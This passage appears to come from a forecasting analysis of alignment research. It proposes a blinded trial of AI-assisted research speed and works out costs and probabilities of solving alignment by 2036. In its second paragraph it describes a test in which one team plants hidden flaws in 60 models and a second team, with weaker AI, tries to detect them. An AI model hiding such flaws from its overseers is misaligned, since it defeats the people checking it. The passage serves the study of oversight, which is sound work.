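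The speed of alignment research is easier to measure. A funder could give 40 researchers similar problems whose answers are hard to check, and randomly assign half a current AI model and half a model from a year earlier. Judges who don't know which model each person used would assess the results. Fewer people should refuse to take part than in a trial that forbids AI, though this one would measure only the gain from newer models. At $150 an hour, four weeks of work by 40 people costs $960,000. If completion times typically vary by a factor of 1.8 between researchers, the estimated speed-up would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to tell a tenfold speed-up from a twofold one.

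Under early arrival, the chance also depends heavily on whether a solution could be close. It would fall from 9 to 2 percent if specialists were sure that the next $2 billion would not be enough. A funder could test how close current methods are by having one team train 60 models with hidden flaws and mix them with sound ones. A second team, using weaker AI models, would try to identify the safe ones. If the second team caught all 60 flawed models, the funder could be 95 percent confident that the team misses fewer than about 5 percent of flaws of that kind. If it missed 20, current methods would be far from justifying confidence in a system smarter than its overseers. A good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because a superhuman system might have flaws that nobody thought to plant.

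A year of research would probably do little to refine the estimates of the upper bound or of the chance that the problem is impossible to solve. The estimate of past spending would be the easiest to improve, since AI companies know what they spend on alignment and a funder could ask them to publish it. The published range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years implies past spending of $0.7 billion to $5.4 billion. If the problem is solvable, the chance of a solution by the end of 2036 is 48 percent with the lower spending figure and 29 percent with the higher one.
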